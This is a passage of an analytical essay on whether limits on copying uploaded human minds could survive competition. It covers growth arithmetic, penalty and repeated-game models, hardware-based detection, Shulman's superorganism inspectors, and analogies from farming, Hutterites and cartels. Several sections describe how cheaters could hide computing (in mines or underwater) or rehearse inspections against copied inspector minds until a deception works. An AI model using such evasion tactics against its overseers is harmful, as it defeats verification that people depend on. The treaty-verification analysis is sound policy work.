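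The coalition could also copy the defector's inventions. Poorer countries have often grown quickly by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and Forethought considers this the best reason to doubt that a leader would pull far ahead. Copying inventions would help less against a defector that was adding uploads. Hanson expects an upload economy to depend less on new ideas than ours does and more on adding workers and machines. The coalition could copy a better battery, but matching the extra workers would mean breaking its own rules.

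A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small nation with a long enough lead in AI could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. So a defector's small size would not protect the limit on copying, but a prompt and united response might.

### Losing resources and losing share

The share formula doesn't show whether those who keep the limit become poorer. In the fast case, their share of world output falls from 99 percent to 50 percent in under seven months, while their own output rises by about 2.6 percent. This is the milder of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted, in which a group's share of the world's wealth shrinks but the group keeps its own resources.

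A country could keep its limit on copying even as its share of the world economy fell, provided richer neighbours left it alone. Hanson expects something like this for people who choose not to make many copies, and describes their descendants as "rich but marginalized". A review in Reason suggests that the human economy might be so small beside the upload economy that nobody would bother to buy it up. It also mentions Hanson's expectation that upload economies and their successors could fill the Earth within a few decades, which would make it harder to be left alone.

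A local limit is in danger when a neighbour can turn its larger share into control of the restrained country's resources. It could do this by force, or through ordinary purchases if the restrained country imported fuel or chips and had to bid against its much richer neighbour. Bostrom notes that strict property rights might confine the loss to resources that nobody yet owned. Even then, citizens could sell their land and mines to foreign uploads at prices they found hard to refuse.

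Open conflict would not necessarily wipe out the less productive side, even though the less efficient of two species competing for the same niche usually disappears. Bostrom points out that people and uploads can form alliances, and he doubts that a war would divide neatly into those who care only about output and those who do not. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, each side would have reason to bargain for new members. Some people who valued leisure might join the eventual winners on good terms and stay safe afterwards. He considers this a risky route to security that would require sacrifices, and nobody can yet make the kind of provable commitment it depends on.

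Losing share of world output would endanger a global limit even if every property right were secure, because the countries that keep the limit also have to enforce it. They could embargo or overpower a defector if they had 99 percent of world output, but might not dare to try with half, so they would need to punish it before it grew too strong.

### If other software did the work more cheaply

All these gains depend on paying demand for uploads' work. Hanson's 1994 argument requires uploads to arrive before human-level AI, which he assumed would be exceptionally hard to design. He described this assumption as an impression from nine years of AI research and acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. In *The Age of Em*, he still expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived.

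In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an undated post written after his book, Hanson argues that uploads could hold many jobs even if other software had already taken most of them. He observes that old technologies tend to survive when the tasks they do are varied. People still walk, for example, despite having cars and trains. Mental work is extremely varied, and he thinks human brains are at a disadvantage mainly because they are stuck with biological hardware. Uploads would run on the same machines as their competitors, so they might win back jobs that people had lost. Hanson thinks his scenario would remain a useful guide even if uploads earned only 10 percent of world income, and he puts the chance that it will prove useful at 80 percent, up from at least 5 percent in the book. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will find a few key insights and quickly build a system that can do almost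 everything.

Hanson has not dropped the scenario. In 2026, Hanson presented *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human uploads after that. Access to the same hardware would then do little to help uploads compete, because each would need far more of it than an AI model. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, though larger future models might reduce that to about 200. The author also argues that much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with paid mental work, so a faithful copy would waste computing power that a purpose-built system could save.

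Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, is less sure that AGI will arrive before uploads. It argues that if AGI has not arrived by the time computing clusters cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, building bigger ones is unlikely to produce it at a worthwhile price, and progress may depend on insights from the human brain. That would be a good reason to study brains, but it would not make uploads profitable, since engineers could use the same insights to build better AI.

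On present evidence, AI seems more likely than uploads to supply cheap mental labour first. If it does, a limit on copying uploads would be much easier to keep. Suppose AI let every economy double once a year, and copying uploads raised the defector's growth rate by a tenth. The difference in growth rates, d, would be about 0.07 a year, and a defector with 1 percent of world output would take 66 years to match the output of the rest of the world. If uploads cost more to run than they earned, copying them would bring no economic advantage, and people would do it only for other reasons, such as company or the hope of living longer.

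But the limit would no longer protect wages, so human pay could collapse even in a country that prohibited every extra upload. Hanson compared owning loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and thought the owners would have hardly any reason to work. People who owned none would have to compete with the AIs.

The competitive pressure would move to AI. Bostrom says that both artificial intelligences and uploads could reproduce almost instantly, and his argument that restrained powers would fall behind applies to both. The growth estimates in the table above were made for AI and robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two equally large countries whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything it produces, while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second,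 so a country could fall behind just by letting its citizens consume more of what they made.

A state that limited the number of AI workers to protect its people's jobs would face the same temptation to drop its limit as one that limited uploads, and probably sooner. Whether AI systems have experiences would make little difference to this competition, though it would affect how much their treatment matters.

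Limiting AI could make uploads profitable again. If a government restricted only one kind of digital worker, employers would pay more for the other. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds that the case for investing in uploads is strongest in a world that has paused AI development, though its author sees only about a 1 percent chance that the world will both agree to such a pause and find uploads useful.

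A rule that covered both uploads and AI systems would also have to deal with hybrids. Engineers might train a smaller AI system to imitate an upload, which could cut the cost enormously. The essay's author thinks such a system could imitate a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years. An employer who wanted a competent contract lawyer might not care whether the system remembered the uploaded person's childhood, and could claim that a law against copying people did not apply to it.

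## Whether forbidden copying could be detected and deterred

Few people would break a limit on copying if they expected to lose more than they gained. A government can find and fine offenders within its own country, but no court can collect a fine from another state, so states have to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter each other.

### The penalty that would deter one offender

Suppose a forbidden copy brings in g a day. The authorities have a chance p of finding it on any given day, and when they do they switch it off and impose a penalty F. Each day of copying therefore earns g and risks an average loss of p × F. The penalty deters if

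p × F > g, or equivalently F > g / p

In the example of the contract lawyers, a strict limit of 1,000 lets an illicit copy earn 90 a day above its hardware cost. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 1,000 each day, the penalty must exceed 90 / 0.001, or 90,000, to deter copying. An illicit copy would run for 1,000 days on average before anyone found it and earn 90,000 in that time, so confiscating its profits would only cancel the gain.

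Looser rules need smaller penalties. Under the tax of 15 a day considered earlier, hiding a copy saves 15 a day, so a fine above 15,000 would be enough at the same odds of detection. Better detection also reduces the penalty needed. If inspectors had a 1-in-100 chance of finding a hidden copy each day, the penalty for breaking the strict limit would only have to exceed 9,000.

The condition assumes an offender who treats a small chance of a huge fine as no worse than paying the average amount for certain. Most people fear ruin more than that, so a smaller fine would deter them. Uploads might be harder to deter. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that selection should favour minds roughly neutral about risk over the long term.

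### Who could pay

The copy is the worst person to fine. If it keeps 5 a day after paying for its hardware and repaying its lender, it would need 49 years to pay 90,000, even if it saved all of it. The threat of switching it off would not deter an upload who regards losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a party. The decision to copy also comes before the copy exists, so any penalty has to deter someone else.

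The lender is a better target, since it takes up to 85 of the 90 and presumably has other assets. But it could set up a separate company for each copy. If each company owned only 10,000, the authorities couldn't collect more than that. To deter copying, they would then need a daily chance of detection above 0.9 percent, which means finding the average copy within about 111 days. A government could counter this tactic by making the companies' owners liable, or by requiring a deposit from anyone who rents enough hardware to run an upload.

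The hardware's owner collects only 10 a day in rent. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection, a fine of just over 10,000 would outweigh that rent, unless the copier offered the owner a share of the profit. People who plan an offence together can agree in advance to compensate one another, so their combined fines must exceed 90,000, however the law divides them. Fining careless owners would still be useful, because an owner who doesn't know about the scheme receives no bribe, and the fine gives that owner a good reason to find out what the tenants are running.

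Customers of illicit copies would be easy to find. If a copy charged 80 a day instead of the usual 100, the customer would save 20, and a fine of just over 20,000 would outweigh the saving. But customers would be hard to blame, because a contract drafted by an illicit copy looks exactly like one drafted by the original, and they may not know which did the work.

Hanson mentions holding all copies of an upload responsible for what any one of them does, and adds that these copy families could insure themselves against the fines. Under a quota that allowed a family 100 lawyers, a fine of 90,000 would cost each of them 900, or nine days' wages. They would have good reason to watch one another, and they would know one another's habits better than any inspector could. Insurance would weaken that incentive but give the insurer a reason to watch them. Hanson also suggests that lenders might refuse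 credit to an upload if another member of its family had deliberately defaulted. Lenders could do the same when a family member had copied illegally. None of this would help under an outright ban on copying, because each family would have only one legal member.

### When states have to punish each other

Suppose two states decide in every period whether to copy. A state gets 5 if it copies alone, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both copy. Each promises to hold back until the other copies, and to copy forever after that. How well these promises deter copying depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value a state puts on a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

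A state that keeps the limit gets 3 in every period, worth 3 / (1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the limit is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5

The earlier table for states A and B, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, gives the same threshold.

If the other state needs k periods to notice and respond, the defector receives a payoff of 5 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. With a delay of five periods, δ must be at least 0.87.

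Both results assume that the injured state can still punish the defector when it finds out. Let q be the chance that it can, and suppose that otherwise the defector goes on getting 5 forever. The condition is then

q × δ^k ≥ 0.5

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts.

| Periods before a response | Punishment certain | 80 percent chance | 60 percent chance | 40 percent chance |
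|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | None |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | None |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | None |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | None |

If the chance of punishment is below half, even a perfectly patient state does better by copying. Delay also reduces that chance because the copying state grows in the meantime. Over five months, its output would increase 32-fold if it doubled every month, but by about 28 percent if it doubled every 14 months, in which case the other state could probably still respond.

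Research on repeated games suggests that detecting and responding to defection quickly helps sustain cooperation. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reviews some of this research, though the paper is about AI agents. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players could change their choice at any moment, they cooperated more when they could react faster. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved that cooperation is still possible when players learn of each other's moves late, provided they wait long enough before responding. That result is of limited use against a defector whose strength doubles while the others wait. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) considers a game played in many places at once, where news of a betrayal takes time to spread. Longer delays leave less time for punishment and can make cooperation impossible.

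Leaders who were uploads might also care less about distant punishments. Hanson observes that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast upload, so investing in the future would be less attractive to it than to a slower mind with the same values. Suppose a leader discounts each year of experience by 1 percent and faces the payoffs above. At human speed, a punishment that was certain to come would deter that leader even if it came 69 years later, but at a thousand times human speed it would have to come within 25 days.

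A state might avoid this by leaving treaties to officials who run slowly, and selection might produce uploads far more patient than people. But inspectors would still need to visit buildings, and governments to move troops or stop shipments, all of which would take about as long as it does now.

### What running a copy would reveal

Making a copy requires only a data transfer, which encryption can disguise, but encryption can't hide the computers, electricity and cooling needed to run the copy. The best evidence on whether inspectors could find these computers comes from research on international agreements to limit AI, which would depend on monitoring the same kind of hardware.

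Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts: stopping monitored computers from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared computers. They expect the third part to fail first as sites get smaller. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the earlier estimate that one upload would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The final column assumes that this requirement falls 200-fold, matching the drop in cost that would let an upload compete with a human professional.

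| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer would see | Uploads now | Uploads after a 200-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 0 | 1 |

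With present hardware, even one forbidden upload would probably need a site large enough to notice. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite pictures, but missed all four of the smaller ones. But nobody would have an economic reason to run the upload until hardware became much cheaper. If it became cheaper mainly by needing fewer chips and less power, copying would start to pay at about the time a single copy could fit in a shipping container.

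Undermining a limit would take thousands of copies, and a thousand containers would be harder to hide than one, but an offender could scatter them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity. Inspectors using a test that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of those data centres would accuse between 100 and 300 innocent owners. States that had promised to respond to the first breach by copying forever could end their agreement over a mistake, so they would need a way to confirm a suspicion before acting on it.

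In his essay, Hanson calculated that with the molecular-scale machinery engineers had begun to imagine in the 1990s, an upload could have a body 7 millimetres tall, run about 260 times faster than a person and use 16 watts. A 10-megawatt site could power 625,000 of them. He pictured billions living in one high-rise building. Inspectors could hardly overlook it, since a billion uploads would use 16 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But a house with a 2-kilowatt supply could contain 125 uploads and look like any other house.

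### Sites that someone is trying to hide

The classifier's results come from data centres whose owners were not hiding them. If owners tried to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. They caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

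A hidden site might be under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data center with 100,000 H100s is technically possible. The best time to find it would be during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. After that, inspectors might have to listen for it with underwater microphones. Old mines would be an easier option for cheating, according to the paper, since technicians could get in to repair the machines and the digging could pass for ordinary mining.

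Buyers also leave records. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, those million chips could run 50 uploads at the present requirement. After the 200-fold fall, they could run 10,000, which is ten times the number of lawyers the strict limit allows.

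New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That is plausible for the next few years, but a limit meant to last for centuries could not depend on a crucial machine having only one supplier.

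Selling the copies' work would create a different kind of evidence. An uploaded lawyer who billed for 60 hours a day would attract attention, but if the rule allowed one running instance at any speed, she could explain that she was running fast. She might attend two meetings at once by switching rapidly between them. To prove that she had a copy, investigators would need to know how fast she was running, so they would still have to inspect the hardware. A state that used its copies for weapons research would have no sales to investigate.

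### Inspecting computers that owners have declared

Many forbidden copies might run in legal data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it, or how much. An inspector outside would see the same chillers whether the machines were forecasting the weather or running a hundred forbidden copies.

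In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely separate ways to check what happens inside sites with thousands of chips. Security features in the chips could record their activity. Devices attached from outside could intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

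One technique is to account for every hour of computing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check it, and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation. Part of the check would be to rerun some of the declared work on a computer both sides trusted.

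Inspectors who checked an upload's work by running it again would break the copying limit they were enforcing. They would have to start a second instance of that person, with the same memories and perhaps the same feelings. They would also hold a complete copy of the person's mind, which is what uploads would most fear having stolen. Inspectors would probably have to make do with power readings and intercepted data.

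Computing accounts would work better for a limit on hardware than for a limit on the number of minds, because they measure chip-hours, and the same number of chip-hours could run one fast upload or many slow ones. States might therefore do better to agree on how much computing each could devote to uploads. This would also prevent a state from getting around a limit on copies by running one upload at a thousand times human speed instead of a thousand at ordinary speed.

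Inspectors would have to trust their own equipment too. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers hid flaws in software for checking nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative then said in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control software. Inspectors can gain confidence in hardware by choosing a device at random from several, buying one without telling the seller what it is for, or taking one apart, but they had no agreed equivalent for software.

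The contest doesn't measure how often a well-funded review would miss such a flaw, because the judges were choosing the cleverest entry and the prize was 1,000 dollars. A government could attempt a much more elaborate flaw, and its rivals could spend much more looking for it.

Inspectors may not always have to find a copy to establish a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear agreements, a state's refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of cheating. If states applied the same presumption to copying, a government that locked inspectors out of a data centre could expect the full penalty. The presumption would be most useful against a state that suddenly filled its legal computers with copies, because the state could do that in days but could not easily hide the loss of access from inspectors.

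### Accomplices and witnesses

People who work at an illegal site may report it. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40 percent a year. That is slightly higher than the 1-in-1,000 daily chance assumed earlier would give, so whistleblowers alone could provide all the detection the example requires.

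But Baker and colleagues stress that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Copying could let an offender rely on fewer, more loyal accomplices. If the site were staffed with 50 copies of one devoted assistant, they would probably all stay silent for the same reasons, so the offender would not face 50 independent risks. The offender could also test the assistant beforehand in a simulated police visit.

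An unhappy illegal copy could be an excellent witness against its maker, but it has good reason to keep quiet if the law would delete it. It might report its maker on its first day if the law let it keep running afterward. Families could abuse that rule by making extra copies that gained legal status by turning themselves in, so the authorities would need to deduct each one from the family's quota. The deduction would also give other family members a reason to report an illegal copy early, before more were made and the family lost more of its quota.

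### Families that limit their own numbers

Families might sometimes keep to a limit without inspectors. Hanson thinks those that centralise their copying decisions to keep prices up would do so partly to recover the cost of training.

In the worked example with 1,000 lawyers, an outsider who adds one more gains 90 a day after paying for hardware. If one family supplied all 1,000, an extra copy would slightly lower every other member's wage, so the family's total income would rise by only 50 a day, or 40 after hardware. The penalty needed to deter the family would therefore be just over 40,000 instead of 90,000. Such a family would stop at 11,100 lawyers anyway, so a quota of 11,100 would need no enforcement against it, but a quota of 1,000 would.

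The family restricts its numbers to make money, so its preferred number would match the public limit only by luck. It must also have no rivals or be able to reach an agreement with them, and the history of cartels is relevant to whether it could. A government could protect one family from competition in return for limiting its numbers, but clients would then pay monopoly prices while the arrangement lasted.

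### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that some groups of copies could cooperate far more closely than a firm or a family does. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members are all ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save the state of a worker at peak concentration, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It might be several times as productive as uploads who wanted to stay alive.

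Shulman thinks some people would probably accept these terms. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He recognises that the question was about a person's future self, not about other copies living at the same time. But a soldier who would die for her country might also be willing to do it repeatedly if another copy could take up her life afterwards.

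Shared aims would keep the family's own members from making secret copies. Shulman argues that a superorganism could refrain from excess copying and maximize its profit without help from the courts. It could keep its members' values from drifting by replacing each member, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved mind.

He extends the idea to treaties between states whose governments consist of copies from different superorganisms. Each state would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would test everybody in the world for violations. The teams would work inside a program whose code everyone could read, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages to the outside would be public and too short to hide a code, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state, forgetting anything they had learned. A country could then admit foreign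 inspectors without fearing that they would reveal its secrets.

This answers one of the hardest problems in arms control: an inspector who sees enough to verify an agreement usually sees enough to help an enemy. But it also makes the inspectors predictable. If a cheating state obtained a copy of the saved mind, it could rehearse an inspection thousands of times until it found a story the inspector believed. The story would probably fool every inspector from that lineage, since they would all start from the same saved mind. Mixed teams would help, because the state would have to deceive inspectors from several lineages at once.

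Superorganisms would be much harder to deter than ordinary people. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could regard the dead as copies to replace once it had built new hardware, perhaps from captured resources. In the repeated game, the threat of getting 1 instead of 3 deters a state only if it minds the lower payoff. A superorganism that grew quickly enough might not face that threat at all, because a large enough economic or technological lead would let it disarm everyone else.

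### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that copies trained for the same job would find it a bit easier to cooperate, but he doubts that this would hold on a larger scale. Both evolution and human organisations produce much more loyalty in small groups than in large ones. Members of a team share aims more than members of a nation do, and even two people with identical values can coordinate badly.

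He also thinks that shared values have drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them afterwards. A superorganism that kept returning to one saved mind would lose what the copies had learned, and the mind that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Humans have already evolved to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

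Hanson sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. A copy could agree before it existed to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

His reply is persuasive about the economy as a whole but weaker against joint inspection. Checking a register or counting running minds is narrow and repetitive, and it may help if the inspector forgets yesterday's visit. The inspectors would also need to share only one commitment, to report any breach they found.

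Contracts are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on copying. A copy could promise never to copy itself, and a lender could require that promise. But if both later wanted another copy, they could agree to cancel the promise. The people harmed would be other workers, who never signed the contract.

### Exempting the inspectors

An inspectorate made of copies would have to break the rule it enforced. Shulman remarks that regulating uploads might be difficult without uploaded police, and he imagines a separate loyal copy watching each of the other residents. Half the population would then be exempt from the limit. In the lawyer example, 1,000 inspectors would cost at least 15,000 a day for hardware and minimum needs, or 15 percent of what the 1,000 lawyers earned. If all the inspectors also secretly practised law, the number of lawyers would double and the wage would fall from 100 to about 71.

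The government could include the inspectors in the quota and publish how many there were. Outsiders could then check the total, but only if they had inspectors of their own. Rival lineages of inspectors could watch one another, as Shulman proposes, but they would all benefit from an exemption that let them copy themselves while everyone else could not. After a few expansions of the inspectorate, most uploads might belong to the lineages that ran it.

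Because a limit on copying doesn't restrict speed, the authorities could instead run one uploaded inspector a thousand times faster than a person and restart it from a backup every few months. It could check registers and power readings quickly enough, but it would have to wait for someone else to open a suspicious warehouse.

The inspectors' values would also matter out of proportion to their numbers. Shulman says a uniform police force of copies could protect a liberal constitution or impose an appalling and permanent tyranny. He fears that by the time uploads could cooperate on this scale, competition might already have produced uploads with inhuman values, who would then enforce those values on everyone. He suggests selecting and testing the earliest uploads for benevolence, before their descendants have any police to command. But somebody would have to choose the tests, and a person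 who wanted obedient inspectors could use the same methods to produce them.

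## Historical cases in which competition overrode restraint

Nobody has had to enforce a limit on copying minds, so the nearest evidence comes from other things that people restrained, or might have wanted to restrain, despite competitive pressure. Among writers on uploads and competition, Assadi discusses the spread of farming, Hanson and Bostrom both mention a religious group with very large families, and Hanson compares illicit copies of uploads with pirated software. Cartels and the firearms policy of Tokugawa Japan do not come from that literature, but they are useful comparisons because each involved a deliberate restriction, unlike the farming and family cases.

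| Case | Who uses it | What a defector gained | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming replaces foraging | Assadi, after Jared Diamond | More food from the same land, and so more people | Thousands of years |
| Groups with very large families | Hanson and Bostrom | A growing share of the population | Numbers doubled about every 16 years at the fastest |
| Cartels | Added for comparison | Extra sales at the high price | About five years on average before collapse |
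| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Added for comparison | A military advantage | Two centuries of restraint, then about 20 years of rearmament |
| Illicit copying | Hanson, for software; music added for comparison | Use or sale of a work without paying its owner | A few years from the first popular music-sharing service to mass use |

### Farming and foraging

Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. According to Assadi, farming societies could therefore support more people, and they tended to win when they fought foragers over land. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) estimates that the world had about 5 million people 10,000 years ago, when they lived as foragers, and about 200 million by the year 1. At that rate, the population doubled about every 1,500 years, too slowly for anyone alive at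 the time to notice.

Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen the change to farming, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The evidence comes mainly from skeletons. Jared Diamond, whose essay called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", described burial mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. Compared with the earlier foragers there, the farmers had nearly 50 percent more tooth defects caused by malnutrition, four times as much anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection.

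Such comparisons are hard to interpret because bone lesions take time to form, as the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992. A skeleton without lesions may belong to someone who died quickly of a disease, and one with lesions to someone strong enough to survive it for years, so a rise in lesions could even accompany better health. Height provides a partial check. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletons of 167 ancient Europeans with their DNA and found that early farmers were about four centimetres shorter, relative to what their genes predicted, than the people who lived before them. This suggests that early farmers, at least in Europe, had poorer food or more illness in childhood.

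How farming spread also matters for Assadi's argument. If foragers copied their neighbours' farming because it appealed to them, competition did not force it on them. Ancient DNA supports displacement in much of Europe, where the first farmers descended largely from people from Anatolia, and in Britain they replaced nearly all of the earlier population. But in the Near East, where farming began, the first farmers were mostly descendants of local foragers. A few groups apparently took up farming on their own, and their descendants then spread over land that other people had been using. This resembles Hanson's account of uploads, in which a few willing copiers are enough to change conditions for everybody.

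Speaking on Hear This Idea, Assadi granted that the example of farming could be wrong and that farming might have been the better life. Foragers left no written record of why they took it up. He said his account is a plausible big picture of one of the most important changes in human history, which he thought was enough to make the worry about the future worth considering.

Foragers never agreed not to farm, so this example cannot show that limits fail. Assadi says that Stone Age technology made worldwide coordination impossible. The example does show how hard such a change is to reverse. Once 200 million people depended on crops, most of them would have starved if they had returned to foraging, which had supported 5 million. A society that wanted to undo a period of free copying could at least run its surplus uploads slowly.

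### Large families and falling birth rates

The Hutterites are an Anabaptist sect who live in communal farming colonies, mostly in Canada and the northern United States. Hanson notes in his 1994 essay that they had averaged nine children per family for a century, and worries that small minorities who value large families could eventually dominate the population. Bostrom gives the same figure, citing a 1953 study by Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer, and attributes it to the Hutterites' opposition to birth control and their belief that having many children is a blessing from God.

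Eaton and Mayer counted 443 Hutterites in 1880 and 8,542 in 1950, so the population doubled about every 16 years. If that rate had continued, there would be 8 billion Hutterites by about 2275.

Hutterite population growth has already slowed. At the old rate, the population would have reached about 165,000 by 2020, but it was closer to 50,000. The Hutterites are still growing much faster than their neighbours, but their average family size roughly halved in two generations, to about five children or fewer by the early twenty-first century, partly because women married later and some used birth control. This happened even though the Hutterites live apart, teach their own children and have religious reasons for wanting large families.

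Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere else too. The United Nations estimates that the world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Hanson, writing when the decline was most obvious in Europe, called it a "temporary aberration" caused by rapid changes in how people live. Bostrom calls it an evolutionary disequilibrium, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children, which led to large families before contraception. He thinks that if technology and society somehow stopped changing, people would evolve either a direct desire for many descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. A culture that opposed birth control might spread even faster than genes for these traits.

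For this to happen, children of large families would have to have large families themselves. Suppose each woman in a group has n children who survive, half of them daughters, and a share r of the children stay in the group and behave as their parents did. The number of mothers is then multiplied by nr / 2 in each generation, so the group grows only if

n × r > 2

With nine children per woman, the group grows if it keeps more than 22 percent of them. That threshold rises to 40 percent with five children and 80 percent with two and a half. Assadi mentioned the Amish as the classic example of a group that might outgrow everyone else, but on Hear This Idea he also recommended a research note in which Kevin Kuruc and colleagues argue that passing fertility from parents to children is not enough for long-term population growth. He considers the question open.

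Some of Bostrom's figures show how the process can fail. He reports that university-educated women have 35 percent fewer children than women with less than seven years of schooling. If daughters got the same schooling as their mothers, educated women would become rarer. Instead they have become far more common, because the daughters of less educated mothers go to school.

The word "temporary" is therefore hard to interpret. Neither author says when birth rates should recover, and both make the recovery depend on selection catching up with a changing world. Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for that. The prediction may prove correct over thousands of years, but more than half a century of falling world fertility is no evidence for it, and Hutterite birth rates have so far fallen too.

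This is only limited reassurance about uploads, because copies inherit values almost intact, so r would start close to 1, and n could be as large as the budget allowed. Nobody forbade the Hutterites to have children, so their growth, like the spread of farming, shows what selection can do where there is no rule against it.

### Cartels

In a cartel, competing sellers agree to keep the price above the competitive level, usually by producing less. A limit on copying would similarly keep wages above the competitive level. Unlike the foragers and Hutterites, cartel members have made an agreement, and each would earn more by breaking it while the others kept it.

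*What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, reviews studies of how long cartels last. The average across those studies was about five years, but few cartels were close to it. Many fell apart within a year, while others lasted more than a decade.

A limit on copying would have to last much longer than the average cartel. For an agreement to have even odds of lasting fifty years, its risk of collapse can be no more than about 1.4 percent a year. For five hundred years, the maximum is 0.14 percent. If every cartel faced the same constant risk, an average life of five years would mean a risk of roughly 20 percent a year, and only about one cartel in 22,000 would last fifty years. That estimate is too low, because cartels evidently differ a great deal, and one that has survived its first few years is more likely to last than a new one.

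Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels had more trouble with new competitors and changing conditions than with cheating by their members. A high price attracts producers who never joined. When demand shifts or someone finds a cheaper method, members have to renegotiate their shares and may fail to agree. Both problems would probably be worse for a limit on copying uploads. A high wage for lawyers would attract anyone with a scan of a lawyer and enough hardware, and a quota that seemed fair when hardware was expensive might seem absurd after hardware prices had fallen tenfold.

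Levenstein and Suslow's later study of prosecuted international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels lasted longer if members who sold too much had to compensate those who sold too little. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. The retaliation may have been a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, since members have little to punish when a cartel is going well. But the finding casts doubt on the simplest way of enforcing a copying limit between states, in which each threatens to abandon the limit permanently if the other breaks it once. A treaty that let a state pay for a small excess might survive mistakes that would end a stricter one.

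Economists know most about the cartels that were caught. Most modern cartels are also illegal, so their members cannot sue one another to enforce their agreements or openly inspect one another's factories, and competition authorities break up many that might have lasted. Governments enforcing a public limit on copying would not have these handicaps.

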